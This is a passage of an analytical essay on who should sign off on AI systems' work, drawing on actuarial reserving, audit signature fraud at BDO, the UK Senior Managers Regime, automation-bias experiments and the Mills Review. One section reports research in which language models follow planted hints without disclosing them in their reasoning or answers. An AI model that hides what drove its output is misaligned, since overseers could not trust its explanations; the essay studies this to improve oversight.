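HIH, one of Australia's largest general insurers, collapsed in March 2001 with a shortfall that the liquidators thought could reach A$5.3 billion. A royal commission led by the judge Neville Owen reported in 2003 that the main cause was HIH's failure to set aside enough for claims. HIH had recorded its actuary's central estimate with no margin, so any claims costs above that estimate reduced its surplus.

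Ray Williams, the former chief executive of HIH Insurance, and Rodney Adler, a former director, went to prison in 2005 after pleading guilty to offences that included making misleading statements. Neither was the company's actuary. Many policyholders lost money, and taxpayers funded a scheme to help some of them.

Australia responded to the failure of the insurer HIH partly by requiring general insurers to appoint an actuary from 2002. Because this requirement came after the failure, the HIH case can't show whether a named signer who feared punishment would have prevented it.

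### Signatures the partners never gave

The best recent evidence of how personal liability can fail comes from auditing. Between 2012 and 2019, a senior manager at the accounting firm BDO copied partners' signatures into 39 audit reports without their knowledge. Two partners who nominally led most of these audits later admitted that they had done little or no work on many of them. For some audits, there was no evidence that they had done any work.

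According to the FRC, BDO's systems let staff create, finish and archive an audit file without the partner knowing, and gave them access to the partner's electronic signature. When a partner left, BDO could pass an audit to a colleague without telling that colleague. In May 2019 a partner discovered an unauthorised copy of their signature on a published report, but nobody investigated the manager responsible, who did it again before BDO suspended them that December.

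The FRC announced penalties against the manager in 2024 and against BDO and both partners in 2025. BDO must also report to the FRC every six months until November 2027 on whether its new controls work.

British audit partners were already personally accountable for the audits they led, but that did not make these two supervise the work. A partner who doesn't know an audit is theirs has no reason to fear the consequences. An insurer that lets an AI agent finish a reserve report and attach the actuary's electronic signature would need better controls than BDO had.

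### What softens the blow

Professional liability insurance pays claims for careless work, up to a limit, and policies usually exclude fraud. Insurance weakens the financial incentive to be careful, but the insurer can raise the premium or refuse coverage after a bad claim. Insurance also makes compensation possible, since few individuals could pay even 1% of Alaska's settlement.

Consulting firms can also use their contracts to limit the damages they would owe. Without a cap, a small firm would have to risk bankruptcy for a modest fee. Suppose a consultant charges the example insurer $100,000 for an opinion, under a contract that caps damages at three times the fee. If careless work leaves the reserve $20 million too low and causes a loss of that size, the insurer can recover only $300,000 and bears the other 98.5% of the loss. In 2006 American banking regulators warned banks that such clauses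 in audit contracts could make auditors less objective. A professional body can still discipline the actuary when damages are capped.

American appointed actuaries also have legal protection when they report an error. Under the NAIC instructions, they are not liable to anyone for what they tell the board or the commissioner in a good-faith attempt to follow the reporting rules. The protection matters because a report can do damage. If the actuary finds that $10 million of payments is missing from the example insurer's records and says that the reserve is inadequate, a lender might withdraw its money and the insurer might blame the actuary. The protection covers that report, but not carelessness in the original opinion.

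A rule for people who sign off on AI systems could copy this, because someone who discovers a fault after approving a system has a strong reason to keep quiet if admitting it invites a lawsuit.

### Senior managers

The UK's Senior Managers Regime, under which executives answer for the parts of the business they run, began with banks in March 2016. The original design presumed that managers were responsible for a breach in their area unless they could show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The government announced in October 2015 that it would drop this presumption, and Parliament removed it in May 2016. The regulator therefore has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps.

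Fines for poor supervision have been rare. The clearest example concerns TSB, a British bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and left many of them unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them properly. A signer might rely on an AI vendor's test results in a similar way.

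In the other well-known case, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

More recent totals contain little information about senior managers, because financial crime investigations dominate the Financial Conduct Authority's work. Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* counts 47 enforcement outcomes in 2025/26, up from 42 the year before. Criminal convictions rose from 5 to 17, and fines on firms fell from 16 to 7.

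Supporters of the regime can argue that it works mainly before anything goes wrong, because managers who know which area they are responsible for keep better records and ask more questions. The small number of fines is not evidence for or against this.

### Deterrence or neglect?

Low penalty counts could mean that actuaries are careful because they fear losing their careers, or that nobody looks hard for bad work.

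The best sign of deterrence in the American figures is the number of requests for advice. The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline answered 114 confidential requests for guidance in 2025, compared with 46 in 2009 and eight in 1992. Some came from actuaries under pressure, including from managers who wanted them to sign defective filings that justify insurance prices, a programme manager who wanted a report altered, and managers who changed carefully chosen assumptions. One actuary asked about signing an opinion when others had done most of the work.

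These actuaries may have asked because they feared discipline or because they wanted to do the right thing. Either way, a professional code gave them a reason to refuse and someone to consult. The figures do not show how many eventually refused, or how many signed without asking anyone.

The way cases begin suggests that actuarial work gets too little scrutiny. Most complaints about British actuaries came from members of the public and other actuaries. In two years, only one came from an employer, although employers see the most work. In audit, by contrast, the FRC sends inspectors to examine files. Its own teams referred 16 of the 44 cases it assessed in 2025/26, mostly after inspections, and three-quarters of the 44 concerned audits. Inspectors also found weaknesses in how auditors had checked insurers' liabilities. If nobody inspects actuaries' reserve work in the same way, a low count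 of actuarial cases is weak evidence that the work is good.

Actuaries also weigh the risk of a penalty against more immediate worries, such as losing a client. Suppose an actuary thinks that signing a doubtful opinion carries a one in 500 chance of discipline that would cost $1 million in lost earnings, while refusing carries a one in ten chance of losing a client worth $100,000. The expected cost is $2,000 for signing and $10,000 for refusing, so an actuary who cared only about money would sign. Many actuaries care about more than money, but a system that relies on penalties should also work for those who care only about money.

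Lawsuits may not change this much, given Lauletta's finding that public pension plans reported stronger finances after a malpractice suit against their actuarial firm.

Regulators could find out whether penalties are rare because signers do sound work or because the disciplinary system misses serious faults. They could choose signed reserve reports at random and have a second actuary examine the full analysis behind each one. American regulators can already request the reports, so the main expense would be paying the reviewers.

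### What heavier liability would do

Supporters of raising low penalties argue that victims would be more likely to recover their losses, and that insurers would charge careless signers more. A signer who could lose their savings would also find it easier to tell a manager that the risk is too great.

The main danger is defensive practice, in which signers protect themselves instead of informing the reader. With a materiality standard of 20% of surplus, the example insurer's actuary must give a warning unless management records a reserve above $95.7 million. An actuary worried about lawsuits could lower the standard to 5% of surplus, or $3 million, and would then have to give a warning for any reserve up to $104.7 million, which includes nearly every reserve in the actuary's range. The actuary would be safer, but a regulator could no longer use the warning to tell weak insurers from sound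 ones.

American audit partners reacted somewhat like this when new rules required them to be named, and they raised more false alarms. They faced only publicity, so a threat to their personal wealth might cause a stronger reaction.

Heavy liability could also reduce the number of people willing to sign. Experienced actuaries with savings have the most to lose, and could move to work that does not need a signature. Small firms might find insurance too expensive and leave the market to a few large ones. Nobody has measured how many signers would leave, and Mercer's two settlements alone are not enough to tell. The risk is greater for AI because insurers have little claims history for setting prices.

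A more proportionate arrangement would make the firm pay for the harm and hold the individual accountable for whether they did the work. BDO's partners failed that standard, because some of their files had no sign that they had taken part. An inspector can check this without deciding whether an estimate was right. Actuaries would also have less reason to hedge, because an honest error would not cost them their savings.

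The FRC expects to examine the use of AI in audit and actuarial work closely over the year ahead. It wants people under investigation to be able to explain and justify how they used AI, and it says that "professional accountability rests with individuals." This is fair only if those individuals have a practical way to check the AI system's work, which a larger penalty would not provide.

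## Can one person check what an AI system has produced?

One person can check an AI system's work on a single reserve, given enough time, but cannot check a million separate decisions. Reviewers also miss errors in the cases they examine. In recent experiments, professionals often accepted wrong advice from an AI system, sometimes after reaching the right answer on their own. Someone can still sign for a million decisions, but can only vouch for how often the system is wrong.

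### Before language models

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating most of a job leaves people with the hardest parts. They have to watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and take over in an emergency with skills they no longer practise.

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how people rely on automation in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right, and the rest worked without it. When the aid failed to alert participants to problems, they missed more of them than people working without it. They also sometimes followed its wrong recommendations when reliable instruments contradicted it, an error psychologists call automation bias.

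A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not eliminate complacency. People become complacent mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, as they would for an actuary with several opinions due by 1 March.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that language models' fluent writing worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

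### How often doctors catch a wrong answer

The best recent experiments come from medicine, where researchers can use cases with known answers. Doctors usually did better with AI than without it, but they missed many of its errors.

In the summer of 2025, a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output. For half of the doctors, the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The advice on the other three cases was sound, so the effect on the cases with errors was probably larger.

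In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources and let them revise their answers. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

In 48 of these decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them, or 65%. They did so in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited source supported the wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they thought none did. The numbers are small, and doctors who were already persuaded may have judged the sources more favorably. Still, an AI agent that attached a reference to every assumption in a reserve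 report might similarly make an actuary less likely to reject a wrong one.

Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rates were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers simulated the product, so these figures may not apply to real clinics.

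*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, provides more encouraging evidence. General cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of the AI system's responses. Cardiologists who oversaw the system usually spotted these details, and made fewer errors overall with its help. However, the 6.5% figure may be too low, because cardiologists could only report the inventions they noticed.

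If an AI system is rarely wrong, even accepting its output uncritically may do more good than harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, while pathologists using it corrected 477 diagnoses they had got wrong without it. Even if they had accepted all 120 errors in cases they would otherwise have got right, the system would have prevented about four times as many errors as it caused.

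The human check may also add little. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial from the same year in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI did not clearly do better than AI alone. In such cases, a doctor's signature gives patients someone to hold accountable but may not improve the diagnosis.

### Loans, jobs and child protection

Reviewers may also have their own biases. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a 2023 experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. Some had advice from an AI system that favoured men and Germans, some from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had none. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had.

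Participants were as likely to follow one system as the other, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Even when the system rated an applicant much higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they often overrode the advice to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

A reviewer who sees one pair of applicants at a time will also struggle to notice that a system favours men, because the pattern appears only across many decisions. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is not enough and recommends continuous monitoring of outcomes.

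The strongest evidence for human review comes from child protection in the United States. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. For a randomly chosen set of families, the social workers deciding whether to investigate could see an algorithm's score, from 1 to 20, for the child's risk of later entering foster care. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigations did not change.

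The social workers did not just follow the algorithm's scores when choosing which children to investigate. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically impossible.

Two features of the work may explain the result. The workers knew things the algorithm did not, such as the details of the latest allegation, and they discussed each case in teams of about five. An appointed actuary may also know things the agent does not, for example that the insurer started paying claims faster last year. An actuary who works alone and sees only the agent's report has neither advantage.

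### Does checking decline over time?

The clearest signs of a decline come from software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who regularly reviewed code from AI agents in public projects, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. They approved the code in 30.1% of the first half of their reviews and 36.8% of the second half. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

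Approvals of code written by people in the same projects fell, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The AI agents' changes did not get shorter either. But the agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not measure whether the code got better. Better code would deserve more approvals and need fewer comments, so the figures are consistent with both complacency and justified trust. Planting errors in the code, as *Who Signs the Opinion?* proposes for reserves, would help distinguish the two.

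Checking less can be a rational choice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who decides how long to spend checking an AI draft. Suppose that:

- finding an error takes five minutes on average
- fixing it takes ten minutes
- an error that gets through costs ten hours, or 600 minutes.

Catching an error therefore saves 590 minutes. If a draft has an error, one minute of checking has roughly a one in five chance of finding it, so that minute saves 118 minutes on average. But most drafts have no error, so the minute is worth spending only if the chance of an error is above one in 118, or 0.85%.

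If the AI system is wrong more than 0.85% of the time, a worker who knows its error rate will keep checking until the chance that an error gets through is down to 0.85%. A better system saves the worker time but lets through just as many errors, until it is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile.

The result depends on how much of the time lost to an error falls on the signer. If the signer loses only one of the ten hours, catching an error saves them 50 minutes instead of 590, and the error rate at which checking saves them time rises from 0.85% to 10%. A signer who considered only their own time would then not check a system that was wrong once in every 15 drafts. This is an argument for making signers bear more of the loss. However, the model is a theory of how people might behave, and Lijo has tested it only on AI reviewers.

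People may not notice that they are checking less. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people working with AI agents said that when they were short of time, they put finishing a task ahead of understanding how the agent had done it. Some realised this only afterwards. An approval button offers little protection. In examining an AI tool for reviewing research papers, *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a single click may record that the user reached a step without ensuring that they checked anything. It suggests requiring more effort at the most important stages, for example by having the user open a cited source.

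### What is known about actuaries

Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on actuaries reviewing reserves. The closest is a small test of AI as a programmer, which Igor Nikitin and Jose Sanchez described in the March 2026 bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute. Sanchez added a new death benefit to a pension model in six hours with his usual methods. The next day he repeated the task, relying on AI as much as possible, and it took eight hours despite the practice.

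The AI system's actuarial calculations were often "almost right", and the user needed several rounds of careful review to correct them. This was one person doing one task, and AI tools have improved since. The paper's more lasting point is that an obvious error is safer than a subtle one, because someone will catch the obvious one.

Reserves are particularly prone to subtle errors. In the Society of Actuaries Research Institute's May bulletin, the actuary Shane Leib writes that "a reserve can be wrong without looking absurd." The example insurer's reserve of 85 looks as sensible as one of 95. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people are more likely to defer to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. If actuaries do the same, they will defer most on the assumptions that take years to prove right or wrong.

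### Can the signer trust the explanation?

A signer who can't redo the work may read the AI system's explanation instead. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An actuary could use this text to check the reasoning behind a development factor, if it showed how the model had actually produced the factor.

Researchers test this by adding a misleading hint to a question, such as a note that a professor prefers answer B. They then see whether a model that chooses B mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, collected 10,506 answers from 12 models that matched such a hint instead of the right answer:

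| Where the hint appeared | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the final answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the final answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases. The share with the hint only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. Young searched for keywords, which can miss a paraphrase, and a mention of the hint does not prove that it led to the answer.

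*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites research with worse results, in which models trained to reason mentioned a hint in less than 20% of the cases where they had used it. The studies used different models and methods, so neither figure shows how often models in general explain their answers honestly.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports earlier findings that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model needs written steps for a long calculation but may not need them to choose between 1.4 and 1.45. Its explanation could therefore be least reliable for the judgement that decides whether a reserve of 85 is reasonable.

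Changing the input and running the system again is a better test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, investigated why Gemma, a Google model, misdescribed the code for a random number generator in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced the mistakes to one in 30, so the names had misled it. A complete investigation of this kind cost about $1 to $2. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help predict which changes would affect its answers.

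An actuary could use the same method. Suppose the agent proposes 1.4 as the lowest acceptable factor, and its files include management's preferred reserve of 85. The actuary could delete that figure and run the agent 30 more times. If it now usually proposed 1.45, which would make a reserve of 85 inadequate, management's figure had influenced the range, even if the report gave a different reason.

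### AI systems as checkers

AI can also help people find errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An AI checker might likewise not notice that a reserve report left out the comparison that gave 85.5. Litvak did not count false alarms, so it is unclear how much work the systems would create for a human reviewer.

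A large AI conference has tried AI reviews of submitted papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) analysed 5,834 survey responses and found that respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The system was less good at judging which problems mattered most.

Several AI checkers may miss the same errors. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that human reviewers' errors partly cancel out, while models trained on similar data make similar errors. Litvak's results suggest that the overlap is only partial, since the systems caught more together than any did alone. An insurer would still be wise not to use the same model to write a report and check it.

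How thoroughly an AI checks also depends on its instructions. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When its instructions gave the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When they understated that rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs.

The way a system presents its work can also affect whether reviewers catch its errors. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors trusted wrong output in 27.4% of cases with a model that only reasoned in text, and did so less often with one that also showed its use of tools. This seems to conflict with Chanda and colleagues' finding that sources made wrong answers more persuasive. One possible explanation is that evidence helps reviewers who check whether it supports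 the answer, but misleads those who only notice that it is there.

### A million decisions a year

Suppose an AI system makes one million decisions a year, and a reviewer needs five minutes to check each one. A reviewer with 1,600 working hours a year can check 19,200 decisions, or about 2%. Checking all of them would take about 52 full-time reviewers.

Checking a random sample is much more efficient than checking every decision. If the reviewer checks 3,000 randomly chosen decisions, which takes 250 hours, and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. If the system were wrong 0.1% of the time, the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 decisions would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is three divided by the sample size.

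| Random decisions checked, with no errors | Reviewer's time | Highest likely error rate | Wrong decisions this allows per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 hours | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 250 hours | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 19,200 | 1,600 hours | 0.016% | About 160 |

After 250 hours of checking without finding an error, the signer can vouch for an error rate but not for each decision. The signer still cannot rule out 1,000 wrong decisions or say which ones they are.

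These figures hold only if the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer catches only 65%, the share of wrong answers that doctors resisted in Chanda and colleagues' study, then even after finding no errors in a sample of 3,000, the error rate could still be about 0.15%, or 1,500 wrong decisions in a million.

The errors may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose a national health service uses the system to decide which emergency patients to send home, and 5% of the patients are over eighty. A sample of 3,000 would include about 150 of them. Even if the system made no mistakes with those 150, its error rate for people over eighty could still be 2%, which is high enough for all 1,000 wrong decisions to be about them. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the reviewer would have to check 3,000 patients over eighty.

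A sample also covers only the period and system version it came from. If the developer updates the model, the signer needs a new sample.

Finally, somebody has to decide in advance what error rate is acceptable, or the signer will have no standard to apply. The right limit depends on how often people made the same mistakes before the AI system was introduced and how much harm each mistake does. Sending home a thousand seriously ill patients could do far more harm than paying a thousand refunds late.

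### Four decisions compared

The table compares an annual reserve with three decisions in which AI could play a large part. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

| Decision | Data | Agreed method | Time until the outcome is known | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual reserve | Years of payment records, which the actuary can compare with the accounts | Several standard methods and written rules, though actuaries can differ on the range | Months to decades | One opinion per insurer per year |
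| Automated insurance pricing | Large numbers of past policies and claims | Established statistics for predicting claims, with less agreement on fairness | About a year for many types of policy | Up to millions of prices a year |
| Medical triage | Symptoms and patient records, often incomplete | Clinical guidelines, which leave room for judgement | Hours to weeks, if the hospital follows up | Thousands a year in one hospital, and millions across a country |
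| Release of a frontier AI model | Test results, which may not resemble real use | No settled way to turn test results into a judgement that release is safe | Days to years, and nobody may trace some harms to the model | A few per company per year |

Actuarial sign-off suits reserves partly because the actuary has only one figure to judge and can spend weeks on it. The actuary doesn't vouch for each claim. If one injured driver receives more than expected and another receives less, the errors cancel out, and policyholders are safe as long as the total is sufficient.

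Even here, a weakness is that actuaries wait a long time for the outcome. In the same May bulletin, Yulia Nechay and Ben Zickel of the company PredicTri suggest giving actuaries an earlier comparison by running a separate machine learning model on the same data. A large difference between the two estimates would prompt the actuary to investigate. The comparison would help most if the actuary finished their own estimate first, because the doctors who saw wrong answers often abandoned their own right ones.

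Of the other three decisions, pricing is the most like reserving. A specialist could sign for the pricing system instead of for each price, and the insurer would soon learn whether its premiums covered its claims. But a system can predict total costs accurately while treating one group of customers unfairly, and good overall results would not reveal this.

Lenders have long faced the same problem. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black and Bogen (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in testing American lending for discrimination. Lenders commonly test for discrimination, mainly because regulators examine them, but their methods vary widely. Someone signing off on insurance pricing would likewise need a regulator to check the tests.

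Actuarial sign-off fits triage less well because errors do not cancel out. A patient wrongly sent home gains nothing if the hospital unnecessarily admits somebody else. A doctor who sees the patient and has time to disagree with the system would need to answer for that patient, and another specialist would need to answer for the system's error rate.

The hospital could learn fairly quickly about patients who went home and got worse, but only if it kept track of those who went to another hospital or died at home. It would not learn which of the patients it admitted would have been fine at home. A system could therefore look safe because it admitted too many people.

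Releasing a frontier model resembles setting a reserve in that it happens rarely, so a signer could spend months on it. But an actuary can compare this year's claims with those of many earlier years, while a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had. The number of conversations also becomes enormous after release. If 3,000 test conversations resembled real use and produced nothing harmful, the rate of harmful conversations would probably be below 0.1%. That would still allow up to a million harmful conversations in a billion.

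A person could reasonably sign a narrower statement about the release, covering, for example, which tests the developer ran, what the results were, and whether they met limits the developer had published beforehand. Another expert could check each part of that statement. A signed opinion that the model is safe would require data and methods that do not yet exist, and an American actuary in that position would have to issue no opinion.

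## Which AI rules already name a responsible person

Few AI rules name a person who must answer for what an AI system does. Britain's rules for financial firms come closest, because they already make a named executive answer for each part of the business. Colorado requires an officer of each insurer to sign an annual statement about the insurer's algorithms. Most other rules put the duties on a company and describe the process it should follow. None of the rules below requires a qualified person to sign an opinion on whether a particular AI system's decisions are sound.

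### Britain: the executives already in post

Britain has no AI law for financial firms. Instead, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which covers how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which covers the soundness of banks and insurers, apply their existing rules. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) summarises the FCA's position as follows: AI does not reduce senior managers' accountability, even when another company supplies the system. The FCA repeated the point in November 2026, when it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

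The Senior Managers Regime applies a reasonable steps test to breaches in an executive's area, and its conduct rules also require executives to take reasonable steps to keep the business under control. Both apply to AI as written.

It is less clear which executive is responsible for AI. The FCA and PRA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms do not need a dedicated senior manager for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall mainly on the chief operations officer, who usually runs technology, and the chief risk officer, who oversees risk controls. But it thinks managers who use AI in their own area could not avoid responsibility by pointing to those two.

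Suppose a home insurer's AI agent wrongly rejects flood claims. The head of claims chose to use it, the chief operations officer's staff connected it to the payment system, and the chief risk officer approved the controls. All three may have to show that they took reasonable steps. That gives the regulator several people to question, but it brings back part of the problem of many hands, which a reserve opinion avoids by having a single signer.

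### Where the Mills Review sees strain

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published on 6 July 2026, drew on 140 written submissions. It sorts uses of AI into five levels according to what the human does, and judges how well the Senior Managers Regime works at each level. The claims examples in this table are illustrations.

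| Level | In an insurer's claims department | How the regime copes, according to Mills |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | A claims handler uses AI to summarise a file | Works effectively |
| 2. Collaborator | The handler and the AI system assess the damage together | Works effectively |
| 3. Consultant | The system recommends a payment and the handler decides | Works effectively, though the handler may need to challenge the system |
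| 4. Approver | The system prepares the payment and the handler authorises it | Accountability is clear, but oversight is harder |
| 5. Observer | The system pays or rejects claims within limits, and a manager monitors the results | A "pressure point", because it is hard to show meaningful human control |

Mills concludes that accountability at the top level remains clear but becomes harder to exercise. The regulator would still know who is responsible, but that person might be unable to explain or prevent what happened. *Who Signs the Opinion?* goes further and rules out a signed opinion at the equivalent level for reserves.

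The review is probably too confident about the third level. Doctors in the diagnosis experiments also made the final decision, and still accepted many of the AI system's errors. A handler who decides every claim is easy to hold accountable, but may not be catching the system's mistakes. Mills does mention the need for effective challenge, and to meet it an executive would have to show evidence that handlers sometimes overrule the system and are right when they do.

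The strain could ease if future models are less opaque, or if better tools for testing AI before and during use help managers show that they took reasonable steps. Mills also gives a reason to keep personal accountability even if neither happens. If firms race to adopt AI, some may treat fines as a cost of growth, but an executive who could be punished personally has a reason to resist.

No firm that contributed to the review wanted to change the accountability model. Respondents to a 2022 discussion paper on AI had already said that existing governance structures and the Senior Managers Regime were sufficient, according to the Bank of England's summary, *FS2/23*. Firms now want an explanation of how the regime applies. TheCityUK, which represents the financial industry, told the review that its members wanted clarity on specific uses of AI, particularly where unregulated technology companies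 are involved. Some members wanted the FCA to publish worked scenarios. Others thought any clarification should address a clearly defined problem for which there was evidence.

Mills recommended that the FCA track how far firms move towards the approver and observer levels, explain how managers can demonstrate reasonable steps, and expect firms to monitor systems after launch as well as test them beforehand. The FCA's board decides whether to act on these recommendations. According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, the review also recommends that the FCA develop AI for its own work only up to the consultant and approver levels, and leave human supervisors responsible for key decisions.

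### How much is reasonable?

Lawyers had been asking for guidance since before the review began. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported similar calls from legal experts a week later.

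The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks past cases offer managers some guidance. Managers should consider what a tool is for, what it depends on, how their company tested and approved it, and how it performs afterwards. Carlos Abarca's fine over TSB's computer migration is consistent with this guidance.

The firm also describes a case that the list does not settle. A manager approves an AI tool after a successful trial, having been told that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly because of limitations that nobody can remove. The tool has imperfect safeguards. Average processing time falls from a month to two days, and 95% of customers get the same outcome as before, but the other 5% suffer serious harm.

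The FCA's rules refer to "personal culpability", which depends partly on whether the conduct was deliberate and whether it fell below a reasonable standard. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that this manager was not culpable, but considers the point arguable under the current rules. With 100,000 customers, the tool would seriously harm 5,000 and give the other 95,000 a quicker answer. Whether approving it was reasonable depends mainly on what the manager knew about the 5% harm rate and what rate the firm had decided to accept. If nobody had set a limit, there would be no agreed standard to judge the manager against.

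On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice from its supervisory work and its testing programmes for firms. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which reproduces an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three areas: customers' outcomes, especially those of vulnerable customers; governance and accountability; and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep services running. The FCA also warned about relying too much on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026).

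Lawyers disagreed about how useful this was. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and prepare evidence. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Rundle has a point about managers' liability. An example of good practice shows a manager what a careful firm did, but not whether a 1% error rate is acceptable or how many decisions to check.

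Vague guidance matters more if penalties are coming, because a manager accused of not taking reasonable steps could argue that no one had said what those steps were. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect supervision and enforcement over failings in AI use that the FCA found at more than 200 firms.

The test should arguably also be flexible. Cormac Bradley, an actuary at the consultancy Broadstone, argues in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass* that insurers use AI across their whole business and need different controls for different uses. The same error limit would make little sense for a marketing tool and a claims agent. But the FCA could let firms choose their own limits, as actuaries choose a materiality standard, provided firms recorded those limits before launch.

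### The April 2026 reforms

The government and regulators have been easing the regime. The first changes took effect on 24 April 2026, and the PRA's *PS12/26* (2026) sets out its part of them. The best-known change applies when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly. A firm used to have 12 weeks to find a replacement and get regulators' approval. It now has 12 weeks to apply for approval, and regulators then have up to three months to decide, so someone without approval could run an area for nearly six months.

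Interim managers now have to follow the senior managers' conduct rules, but the PRA considers how long someone has been in post when it judges whether they took reasonable steps. An interim manager who inherits an AI claims agent in their first week can therefore expect some leniency, and the manager who approved it may have left. A successor at Equitable Life had a similar problem with the side letter. A signed statement about the system's condition at each handover would help the next manager know what they are taking on.

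A second round of reforms would go further, with the PRA planning to consult on reducing the number of posts that need its prior approval. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* repeats an ambition, shared with both regulators, to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability robust. Much of that burden is paperwork, and removing it may not weaken anyone's accountability. But prior approval is when a regulator can ask whether a proposed head of claims understands the AI system they will be running.

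### American insurers and banks

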